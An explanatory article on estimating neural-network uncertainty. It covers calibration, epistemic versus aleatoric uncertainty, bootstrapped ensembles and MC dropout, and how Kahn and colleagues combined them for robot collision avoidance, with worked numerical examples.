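# Combining Bootstrapped Ensembles and Dropout to Estimate a Neural Network's Uncertainty and Guide Its Decisions

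## Why a trained network does not report its own uncertainty

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which are set by fitting it to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and usually returns only a prediction, so a user cannot tell whether the training data included thousands of similar examples or none. Several methods try to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) combined two of them. They trained several networks on resampled copies of one dataset (the bootstrap) and randomly switched off units in each network while it made predictions (dropout). They used the spread of the resulting predictions as their estimate of uncertainty, and their robots moved more slowly where the spread was wide.

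### Learning from labels

Suppose a robot with a camera has collected a store of images, each with a label: "collision" if it hit something shortly afterwards, "no collision" if it did not. The network turns an image into a single real number f, the logit, which can lie anywhere from far below zero to far above it. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability of collision:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

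A logit of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −4 gives 0.018. Training compares p with the label using the cross-entropy loss, which equals −log p when the label is "collision" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no collision". If a collision followed, the loss is 0.13 for an output of 0.88 and 4.0 for an output of 0.018. Training then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, takes another image, and repeats this many thousands of times.

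The network is trained discriminatively, which means it learns to predict the label from the input without modelling which inputs are likely. It applies the same arithmetic to a picture of a familiar corridor and a picture of the bottom of a swimming pool, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each.

On familiar images, that number can be read as an estimated probability, because the network is trained with cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) explain in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that the expected value of such a score is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If 30 of every 100 images of some kind precede a collision, an output of 0.3 gives the lowest average loss on them. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration,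 and real networks are often poorly calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that calibration had worsened even as networks became more accurate. They also found a remedy that takes little computation, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current vision models tend to be underconfident, whereas older ones were overconfident.

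Calibration is an average over a set of inputs, so a network can be perfectly calibrated on images of corridors and still be arbitrarily wrong about images of swimming pools.

### Confidence far from the data

An input unlike those in the training data is an out-of-distribution input. The training loss contains no term for such inputs, so the network's output on them is a by-product of weights fitted to other data. We can work out how the output behaves on such inputs for networks of ReLU units, which are very common. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The collision network of Kahn and colleagues had two layers of 40 such units. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region the logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

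If we multiply all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor t, the scaled image eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because the regions are finite in number and convex. From then on the logit is a·t + b for some fixed a and b. Unless a is zero, the logit goes to plus or minus infinity as t grows, and the probability goes to 1 or 0. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the multi-class version for almost every starting image, under a mild condition on the weights. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because an unbounded logit divided by a constant is still unbounded.

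They also tested this on images of random noise, looking for the smallest scaling factor at which a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour photographs.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values are bounded. The problem is milder within the valid range. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.83 on noise. Confidence was lower on the house numbers and noise, but still far above the 0.1 that would indicate no preference among the ten classes.

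*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang et al., 2023) reports that predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs moved away from the training data. This constant was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. The drift is useful for detecting unfamiliar images, but it can mislead a robot that uses the predictions to avoid collisions. If one in ten training images preceded a collision, the best guess without seeing the image is a collision probability of 0.1, and a robot that relied on it would drive into an unfamiliar room fairly fast.

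Changing the architecture can prevent a classifier from becoming arbitrarily confident far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably dominates the original classes as inputs move far from the data. However, most of the unexpected inputs a robot encounters are too close to the training data for this guarantee to apply.

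### What a variance output learns

An obvious alternative is to have the network output its uncertainty as a second number. Let the task be to predict a distance y, and let the network return both a mean μ and a variance σ². The usual loss, up to a constant, is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The network learns σ² without labels for it. For a group of similar training images with average squared error s, setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = s, so training moves the second output toward the typical squared error on images of that kind. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) found that σ² was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another, all places where depth is hard to judge from a single picture.

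An image unlike any in the training set has no training error for σ² to match, so σ² is as arbitrary there as μ. Kahn and colleagues rejected learned variances because they measure the noise in the data and give no meaningful sign of what the model has failed to learn. The noise estimate can also be wrong. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) lists overfitting of the variance among the known problems. A large network can fit its training labels so closely that the errors, and with them σ², shrink towards zero.

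Kendall and Gal trained a depth-estimation network on the Make3D dataset and tested it on Make3D and on NYUv2, an unfamiliar set of indoor scenes. The learned variance was slightly lower on NYUv2 (0.461) than on Make3D (0.485), while the variance across repeated predictions with dropout left on (MC dropout) was higher, at 4.87 compared with 2.78. When they used only a quarter of the training data, the MC dropout variance rose to 7.73 on Make3D and 15.0 on NYUv2, while the learned variance on Make3D barely changed.

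Their own classification experiment contradicts their conclusion that noise estimates do not increase on unfamiliar data. When a network trained on street scenes was tested on the indoor images, the entropy they attributed to noise more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The variance of the logits under dropout still increased far more, almost ninefold.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The two quantities in that experiment are called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. If a door ahead of the robot swings open half the time, and nothing in the image shows when, a thousand more images of the door will only confirm that the probability is one half. Epistemic uncertainty, which some papers call model uncertainty, comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it.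 For example, it is high when a robot that has never encountered a glass wall approaches one.

*JUCAL* (2026) clarifies both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knew the exact probability of each label for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if a label's probability were 0.5. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements, so a microphone that picked up footsteps behind the door might remove most of it.

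The distinction matters because different decisions call for different quantities:

- **Exploration** calls for epistemic uncertainty, since new data are worth most where knowledge is thin. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that aleatoric uncertainty can be irrelevant or even harmful here. A robot that sought out whatever it could not predict would spend its days at the swinging door.
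- **Accepting a known risk** is a matter of aleatoric uncertainty. If a gust of wind causes a crash on one flight in fifty along some route, practice will not change the figure, and the operator has to decide whether the route is worth it.
- **Caution** in a new place depends on epistemic uncertainty, on top of whatever risk is already known. Slowing down makes sense because the robot can gather data cheaply and speed up later.

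*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) tested the point about exploration on three toy problems, using the model's uncertainty to choose which data points to label next. Selecting points by epistemic uncertainty alone gave better predictions than selecting by total uncertainty on two of the three problems (average test log-likelihoods of −1.79 against −1.92, and 1.18 against 0.57; higher is better). On the third, the two criteria ranked the points similarly and gave about equal results.

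The claim that more data could reduce epistemic uncertainty needs a qualification. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which every training input is 0 and each label is a fair coin flip. The label at input 1 is a hidden bit, fixed in advance. Someone asked to predict that bit knows nothing about it, and a billion more examples at input 0 would not help, but a single observation at input 1 would reveal it. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore be reduced by the right data, which need not be more of the data already collected.

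### Reading uncertainty from disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty is hard to measure with a single network because there is nothing to compare its output with. An ensemble is a set of networks that all learn the same task, so their outputs can be compared. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble and recommend using five networks. Every network trains on the same full dataset. The networks differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A bootstrapped ensemble also gives each network its own resampled dataset. MC dropout instead draws many varied predictions from one network.

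The loss pushes all the networks towards the same outputs where training examples are dense, but it does not constrain them where there are none. Their predictions there can differ because the networks started with different weights and trained on different data. This disagreement is meant to indicate epistemic uncertainty, but Young proves that in some settings it reflects the training procedure instead.

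Three measures are common in this literature. Let M networks output collision probabilities p₁ to p_M for the same image, and let p̄ be their average.

The **variance across predictions** is the average squared distance from p̄:

V = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

One can compute it on the logits instead of the probabilities. If each network m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the ensemble's total variance is the average of the σₘ² plus the variance of the μₘ. Depeweg and colleagues identify the first term with aleatoric uncertainty and the second with epistemic uncertainty.

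The **predictive entropy** is the entropy of the average prediction, in bits:

H = h(p̄), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when p̄ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p̄ = 0.5. It measures total uncertainty, whatever the source.

The **mutual information** is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

I = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pₘ)

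Four pairs of networks show how the measures differ.

| Outputs of the two networks | Average | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last three pairs have the same average and the same predictive entropy, so those two numbers can't distinguish them. When both networks predict 0.5, each has an entropy of 1 bit, and subtracting that from the predictive entropy gives 1 − 1 = 0. Both have learned that the two outcomes are equally likely, as with the swinging door. When one network predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, each has an entropy of 0, and the subtraction gives 1 − 0 = 1 because the networks are certain but contradict each other.

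Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used mutual information to choose which examples to label, and called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Mutual information here is the amount of information the true label is expected to give about which model is right. In the last row, one label settles which network is right, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. In the second row, the label favours neither network, so the mutual information is 0 bits.

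The choice between variance and entropy should depend on how errors are penalized. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that the expected loss from the best available action equals the variance if the penalty is squared error and the entropy if it is logarithmic loss. They are more critical of mutual information, which many papers treat as the amount of uncertainty that unlimited data would remove. It is only an estimate of that amount, based on the models at hand, and can be far off.

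The last row of the table is disputed. *Position* (2025), a critique of the dichotomy, considers two models that are certain of opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that could still explain the data, because only two are left. Methods based on ensembles and dropout use the first meaning. There is good reason to use it for a robot that has to choose a speed, because in that case one of the two networks predicts a crash.

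## Bootstrap and test-time dropout as separate methods, up to 2016

Statisticians developed the bootstrap to estimate how much a result would change if the data had been different, and deep learning researchers developed dropout to help networks do better on new examples. By 2016, researchers had adapted both methods to measure a neural network's uncertainty by generating varied predictions for the same input.

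### Efron's bootstrap

Suppose a statistician computes an estimate, such as a median, from n data points and wants to know how far it would have moved with another sample from the same source. Collecting hundreds of new samples would answer the question but is rarely possible. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed drawing the new samples from the data already in hand:

1. Draw n points from the dataset at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some points will appear several times in this bootstrap sample and others not at all.
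2. Compute the estimate again on the bootstrap sample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are B estimates.
4. Take the spread of the B estimates, for example their standard deviation, as the uncertainty of the original estimate.

The bootstrap relies on the plug-in principle. The uncertainty of an estimate depends on the distribution F that produced the data, which is unknown. The bootstrap replaces F with the empirical distribution F̂, which gives probability 1/n to each of the n observed points. Drawing from F̂ is the same as drawing from the dataset with replacement. If F̂ were equal to F, the only error in the bootstrap's estimate of uncertainty would come from using a finite number of resamples, B. Otherwise, the error also depends on how close F̂ is to F and on how sensitive the estimate is to the difference.

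We can check the method on a case with a known answer. Suppose a robot collides on 30 of 100 runs. Each draw in a bootstrap sample is then a collision with probability 0.3, so the resampled collision rate has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.0021 and a standard deviation of 0.046. The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion gives the same number.

The bootstrap is more useful for estimates that lack a simple formula, such as the median, which was Efron's leading example. The jackknife, an older method that recomputes an estimate n times, leaving out one point each time, gets the variance of a median wrong even with unlimited data, whereas the bootstrap gets it right in the limit. With small samples the bootstrap is rough. Efron simulated 200 datasets of 13 points each and estimated the typical error of the median from each one. The estimates averaged 1.01, close to the true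 value of 0.95 on the scale he used, but their standard deviation was 0.31, so a single dataset could easily give an answer a third too high or too low.

### How much of the data a resample holds

The chance that one draw misses a particular point is 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n of them miss it is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

which approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows. A bootstrap sample therefore holds about 63.2% of the distinct points on average. The figure is already 64.2% at n = 20. Repeats fill the remaining places: in a large dataset, about 37% of the points do not appear, 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% three times or more.

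A network trained on a bootstrap sample typically misses more than a third of the available examples, which can make it less accurate. Years passed before researchers thoroughly tested whether the added variety among networks was worth that loss.

Donald Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap, from 1981, leaves out no data points. Barrientos and Peña (2020), in *Bayesian Bootstraps for Massive Data*, describe it as the Bayesian analogue of Efron's method. It gives every point a random positive weight instead of a whole-number count, which can be zero. The weights add up to 1 and follow a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1. One way to produce them is to draw an independent exponential random number for each point and divide each number by their total. Every point then has some influence, but about one weight in ten is less than a tenth of the average. To train a network this way,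 one multiplies each example's loss by its weight. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, chose these weights for their experiments because they expected networks to fit the data better when no example was missing.

For a neural network, step 2 of the bootstrap means training a whole network, and the spread in step 4 is the variation among the B predictions for the same input. As in a deep ensemble, the networks also start from different random weights, which adds to the spread. Resampling cannot add kinds of input that the dataset lacks. For example, if no training image shows a glass wall, no image in a bootstrap sample will show one either.

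### Dropout as a training method

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. For each training example, dropout sets each unit to zero with probability r, the dropout rate. The pattern of kept and dropped units is called a mask. The network computes its output with the remaining units, training adjusts the weights, and the next example gets a new mask. Because any unit may be missing, the network cannot depend on one specific combination of units.

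The standard practice at test time is to switch dropout off and multiply the weights by 1 − r, which keeps each unit's average contribution the same as in training. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from three hidden units, worth 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the dropout rate is 0.5. The eight possible masks give outputs of 0, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, which is also the output with dropout off and the weights halved. Their variance is 0.375, and the standard practice throws this information away. (In networks with several layers, scaling the weights only approximates the average over masks, because the later layers are not linear.)

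### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

MC dropout keeps the dropout masks on at test time and uses the variation between predictions to estimate uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) gave a theoretical reason for this in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which they first posted in 2015 with the full derivation in a long appendix. They argued that ordinary dropout training approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The argument is easier to follow in terms of a network's weights.

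A Bayesian starts with a prior p(ω), which describes how plausible each setting ω of the weights is before any data are seen. Given training inputs X and labels Y, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior p(ω | X, Y), which assigns more probability to weights that explain the labels. The prediction for a new input is the average of the network's predictions over the posterior. Epistemic uncertainty is high when plausible weights give different predictions.

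Computing the posterior exactly is not feasible for networks of practical size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ∫ q(ω) log [ q(ω) / p(ω | X, Y) ] dω

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It contains the unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising a quantity that does not, the evidence lower bound:

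ELBO = ∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω − KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is high when weights drawn from q explain the labels well. The second penalizes q for moving away from the prior. The ELBO is a lower bound on log p(Y | X), the log probability that the whole model gives to the labels. The gap between the two is exactly the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q whose random draws are dropout masks. For each layer i,

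Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the random weight matrix, Mᵢ is a non-random matrix that training adjusts, and zᵢ is a mask whose entries are 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise. The matrix diag(zᵢ) has the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying Mᵢ by it sets the column for each dropped unit to zero.

With this choice, maximising the ELBO turns into ordinary dropout training:

- **Fitting the labels.** The first term of the ELBO is a sum over the N training examples, and each part of the sum is an average over all masks. Substituting the value for a single random mask gives the right answer on average, and dropout training already does this.
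- **Staying near the prior.** The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/l², where l is the length-scale. A large l favours small weights and smooth functions. The penalty then comes out, approximately, as a multiple of the squared weights.
- **Rescaling.** Let the noise in the labels have variance 1/τ, where τ is the precision. Dividing everything by τN leaves the best weights unchanged.

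The quantity to minimise is then

J = (1/N) Σₙ [ −log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ) / τ ] + Σᵢ [ (1 − r) l² / (2τN) · ‖Mᵢ‖² + l² / (2τN) · ‖mᵢ‖² ]

The first sum is over the training examples. Example n has input xₙ and label yₙ, and ω̂ₙ denotes the weights under the mask drawn for that example. The second sum is over the layers. ‖Mᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Mᵢ, and mᵢ contains the layer's biases, the constants added to the inputs of its units.

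When the label is a real number, the first sum is half the average squared error plus a constant. The second sum is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, with strength λ = (1 − r) l² / (2τN) for the matrices. J is therefore the loss that many people were already minimising. If the argument holds, a network already trained with dropout can give uncertainty estimates without retraining.

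A q that puts all its probability on isolated points has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, so the penalty would be infinite whatever the weights. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by giving each point a fixed width so small, for example 10⁻³³, that a computer rounds it away. The term that was infinite becomes a large constant, which does not affect training. Their formula for the penalty is also an approximation that requires many hidden units.

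### The predictive mean and variance

To make a prediction, MC dropout runs the network T times on the same input with a new mask each time, which yields outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. If the output is a single real number, the predictive mean and variance are

ȳ = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

Var ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ȳ²

The last two terms of the second formula are the variance across the passes and represent epistemic uncertainty. The first term, 1/τ, is the aleatoric part and is the same for every input. It follows from the training settings through τ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nλ). With a dropout rate r of 0.5, a length-scale l of 1, N = 1,000 training examples and a weight decay λ of 0.0001, τ is 2.5 and the noise variance 1/τ is 0.4. If the passes vary as in the three-unit example, the total variance is 0.4 + 0.375 = 0.775. A range calculated without 1/τ describes the average label at that input and is too narrow for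 an individual label. In their benchmark experiments, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that worked best on held-out data and calculated the weight decay from it.

Classification has no added noise term. Each pass gives a set of class probabilities, and the T passes replace the M networks in the formulas for predictive entropy and mutual information.

Gal and Ghahramani tested how the variance behaves away from the data by training networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and predicting concentrations beyond the measured period. Standard dropout gave a poor prediction for a distant date, with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's prediction was also poor, but with ReLU units its standard deviation grew with distance from the data. With tanh units, whose outputs level off, the standard deviation stayed bounded. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their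 plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

In another test, they gave a digit classifier 12 images of the same handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. It labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images it labelled 5, the probability of that class varied across almost the entire range from 0 to 1 between passes, even though the prediction from a single pass could be very confident.

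They also compared MC dropout with two earlier approximations to Bayesian networks on ten regression datasets. Dropout had the best log-likelihood (the log of the probability given to the true labels) on all ten, but that score depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. On the Boston housing data, dropout scored −2.46, and the same network with a dropout rate of zero scored −2.59. The network without dropout had no epistemic uncertainty, yet it scored almost as well as the better of the two earlier methods (−2.57), which was designed to measure it.

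The variance also has no fixed scale. Gal and Ghahramani state that their method is not calibrated. In their example, a standard deviation of 5 is alarming if most inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but reassuring if most are between 10 and 15. They suggest ranking an input's uncertainty against that of other inputs instead of relying on the raw number.

### Why variational approximations tend to be too confident

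Variational inference minimises a KL divergence that is averaged over q. If q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, a very large ratio q/p there makes the divergence large. If q leaves out a region where the posterior has plenty of probability, that region contributes nothing to the average, and the divergence increases only because q is somewhat too concentrated elsewhere.

If a posterior has two equally likely peaks, far apart, with almost no probability between them, a q that matches one peak perfectly and leaves out the other has a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.69. A single broad bell curve that covers both peaks would put much of its probability in the empty space between them and could have a much higher divergence. Minimising the divergence then favours the q that matches one peak, and the predictions that the other peak would have produced are lost.

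A similar loss occurs when the posterior has a single peak but q treats correlated weights as independent. If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the best independent q gives each weight only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its true variance.

Dropout's q is more complex than a single bell curve, because each mask gives a different set of weights. But every set is made by deleting columns from the same matrices Mᵢ, so no mask can reach a very different network that would explain the data equally well. A bootstrapped ensemble is more likely to include such a network, because its members start from different weights and train separately.

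The dropout rate also fixes the size of the random variation relative to the weights before training begins. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) points out that this does not fix the variance of the predictions, because training shapes how the layers transform the variation. But the masks do not depend on how much data the network has seen, and a later proof showed that duplicating every data point leaves the dropout distribution unchanged.

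### Bootstrapped DQN and its objections to dropout

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues chose the bootstrap over dropout. They modified DQN, a program that learns to play video games by estimating each action's value, the total future reward expected after taking it. DQN explores by occasionally acting at random. Bootstrapped DQN instead maintains K different value estimates, picks one at random at the start of each game and follows it until the game ends. If that estimate is too optimistic about an unfamiliar action, the program tries the action, and the result corrects the estimate.

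Training K full networks would take a lot of computation, so the K estimates come from separate output branches, or heads, on one shared network. Each head trains on its own random subset of the experience. Osband and colleagues note that the shared part saves computation but makes the heads less diverse.

They first tested the method on a chain of N states, where the program must keep moving in one direction to find the best reward. Strategies that do not plan their exploration several steps ahead need at least 99 + 2^(N−11) attempts on average, which is 611 for a chain of 20 and more than half a million for a chain of 30. Only bootstrapped DQN still performed well on longer chains. Two variants with the same network design failed, one that chose a new head at every step and one that let the heads vote on each action, so the way a system uses its uncertainty estimates can matter as much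 as the method that produces them.

On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN with ten heads reached human-level scores 30% faster than DQN on average. "Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" reports that, surprisingly, performance hardly depended on how much data the heads shared, so its main Atari experiments trained every head on all the data, with no resampling. The heads differed because they started from different weights and learned from their own estimates of future reward.

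The comparison with dropout used a much smaller problem. Osband and colleagues generated 20 points from

y = x + sin(4(x + w)) + sin(13(x + w)) + w

where w is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The values of x lay between 0 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 1, which left a gap where a good method should be uncertain. They trained 50 networks, each with two layers of 50 ReLU units, on 50 bootstrap samples, and judged the resulting spread reasonable. They reported that they could not get effective uncertainty estimates from dropout on this problem. Their appendix lists three faults:

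- At x = 0.75, inside the gap, the average prediction was far outside the range of any actual data. They attribute this to dropout's making only local changes to a single fitted network.
- The curves produced by individual masks were spiky and did not look like plausible functions.
- The uncertainty fell almost to zero wherever there were data.

They tried adjusting dropout to remove the last fault, but concluded that it was inherent to the method. They illustrated this with an example from Gal's website in which the labels in one region have very different values. A network trained on squared error converges to the average of those labels, and its predictions under different dropout masks stay close to that average. Bootstrapped networks train on different subsets of the labels, so they arrive at different averages.

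The example shows a real difference, but a narrow spread around the average can be correct. With 10,000 noisy labels at one input, the true average is known very precisely, and the noise belongs in the 1/τ term. The objection is stronger when there are few labels. Four labels with a standard deviation of 1 determine the true average only to within about 0.5, so a method that reports almost no epistemic uncertainty there is overconfident. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that dropout may still be approximating its Gaussian process correctly, and that any method assuming equal noise everywhere could behave the same way.

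This comparison provided limited evidence because it used one artificial dataset of 20 points and relied on plots judged by eye, with no numerical score reported. Gal and Ghahramani reported favourable results for dropout on ten benchmark datasets but did not compare it with a bootstrapped ensemble. In 2016, neither side had shown which method gave better uncertainty estimates for large networks.

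### What each method costs

The difference in cost was clearer:

| Method | Training runs | Weights to store | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble of B networks | B | B full sets | B passes |
| One network with K heads | 1 | One shared part and K heads | 1 pass through the shared part, K through the heads |
| MC dropout | 1 | 1 full set | T passes |

Training an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. MC dropout with ten passes avoids the extra training but needs twice as much computation as that ensemble for each prediction. Gal explains that the time need not increase in proportion, because a graphics processor can handle many copies of the same input together, each with a different mask. An ensemble's training runs can also proceed in parallel if there are enough machines. Using heads is a compromise. Bootstrapped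 DQN with ten heads and no resampling took less than 20% longer to run than DQN.

Osband and colleagues suggested that disagreement among the heads could be crucial where poorly understood actions are dangerous, but their experiments used it to encourage exploration. Kahn and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had used the bootstrap to estimate a deep network's uncertainty for safety. Their robots needed to avoid the kind of unfamiliar action that bootstrapped DQN was designed to try.

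## How the two were combined in 2017

Kahn and colleagues combined the two methods in a dropout ensemble, a set of separately trained networks that each use MC dropout. They trained the networks on resampled data, whereas some dropout ensembles train every network on the full dataset.

Each network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of H velocity commands, and outputs the logit of the probability of a collision during that sequence. For the same image, the logit can be low for turning away from a pillar and high for flying straight at it.

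### Training the networks

The training data come from the robot's own earlier runs, which Kahn and colleagues cut into subsequences of H time steps. Each subsequence provides an image, the commands that followed it, and a label for whether the robot hit something during those steps. The algorithm then does the following for each of B networks:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the subsequences.
2. Give the network random starting weights.
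3. Pick one subsequence from the network's own sample and draw a new dropout mask.
4. Run the masked network on that subsequence, compute the cross-entropy loss and adjust the weights to lower it. Weights attached to a dropped unit do not change in this step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of iterations.

Whenever the robot has collected more runs, the procedure starts again on the enlarged dataset with new random weights.

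Step 1 resamples subsequences instead of whole runs, which probably makes the networks too similar. The bootstrap assumes that data points are independent, but subsequences from one run show much the same scene. If a run yields ten subsequences, the chance that a bootstrap sample from a large dataset misses all ten is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. Nearly every network therefore trains on part of every run, and the networks are likely to disagree less than if each had trained on new runs. Resampling whole runs would avoid this problem.

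### Sampling the predictions

To evaluate one image and one planned sequence of commands:

1. Pick one of the B networks at random.
2. Draw a dropout mask for it.
3. Run the masked network and record the logit.
4. Repeat, then compute the mean and variance of the recorded logits.

Running every network the same number of times is more reliable than picking networks at random. With five networks and ten random picks, each network has an 11% chance of never being used. Kahn and colleagues describe several passes through each network but do not state how many dropout masks they drew.

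The robot then chooses its speed using a cost function that includes the standard deviation. Kahn and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the logits because the sigmoid shrinks differences near 0 and 1. For example, it converts logits of −8 and −4 to probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.018.

### The reasons for using both

Kahn and colleagues considered the bootstrap the better-founded method because of its theoretical guarantees, but a robot has time to run only a few networks, which often give an inaccurate estimate of uncertainty. In simulation, they used 50 networks and a dropout rate of 0.2. On the physical robots, real-time constraints limited them to five networks, and they used a dropout rate of 0.05. The quadrotor's planner compared 190 possible movements at every time step, so even with one dropout mask per network, 50 networks would need 9,500 passes per step, compared with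 950 for five networks.

Kahn and colleagues called dropout a computationally efficient approximation to an ensemble, but noted that it underestimates uncertainty. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, wrote that the underestimate can be severe. They kept dropout but replaced the KL divergence in the training loss with alpha-divergences, which can avoid the problem.

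Masked versions of one network differ too little, partly because they share weights. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) suggests that training also makes their outputs more similar, because it has to make every combination of units predict well. *Ex uno plures* (2021) addresses this with a fixed set of masks that do not overlap, which splits one network into several smaller ones that train independently.

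These are good reasons to be dissatisfied with either method alone, but they do not show that adding the two estimates gives an accurate one. The bootstrap estimate from five networks is noisy, and adding the dropout estimate, which tends to be too low, does not remove that noise.

### What each part adds to the variance

Kahn and colleagues used only the total variance of the logits. The law of total variance splits that total into a part from dropout and a part from differences between networks. Kahn and colleagues did not do this analysis or the sampling-error analysis that follows. We derive both from textbook results.

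Let m_b be the mean logit of network b over all its masks, v_b the variance of its logits around that mean, and m̄ the average of the B means. The distance of any one logit f from the overall mean has two parts:

f − m̄ = (f − m_b) + (m_b − m̄)

We square both sides and average over masks and networks. The cross term, 2(f − m_b)(m_b − m̄), averages to zero, because within each network the values of f − m_b average to zero. This leaves

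Var(f) = (1/B) Σ v_b + (1/B) Σ (m_b − m̄)²

The first term is the average variance within networks, which comes from the dropout masks drawn at test time. The second is the variance between the networks' means, which comes from the resampled data, the random starting weights and other random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

The formula has the same form as the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty described earlier for networks that output a mean and a variance. However, neither term here measures noise in the data, and both are close to zero for the swinging door once every network has learned the door's odds.

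Suppose three networks, with two masks each, give the following logits:

| Network | First mask | Second mask | Mean | Variance within the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

We first treat these six logits as the complete set of possible outputs. The overall mean is −1.33, and the average variance within networks is 0.25. The three means differ from the overall mean by −1.17, −0.67 and 1.83, so the variance between networks is

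(1.36 + 0.44 + 3.36) / 3 = 1.72

The total variance is 0.25 + 1.72 = 1.97, which gives a standard deviation of 1.40. Differences between networks account for 87% of the variance.

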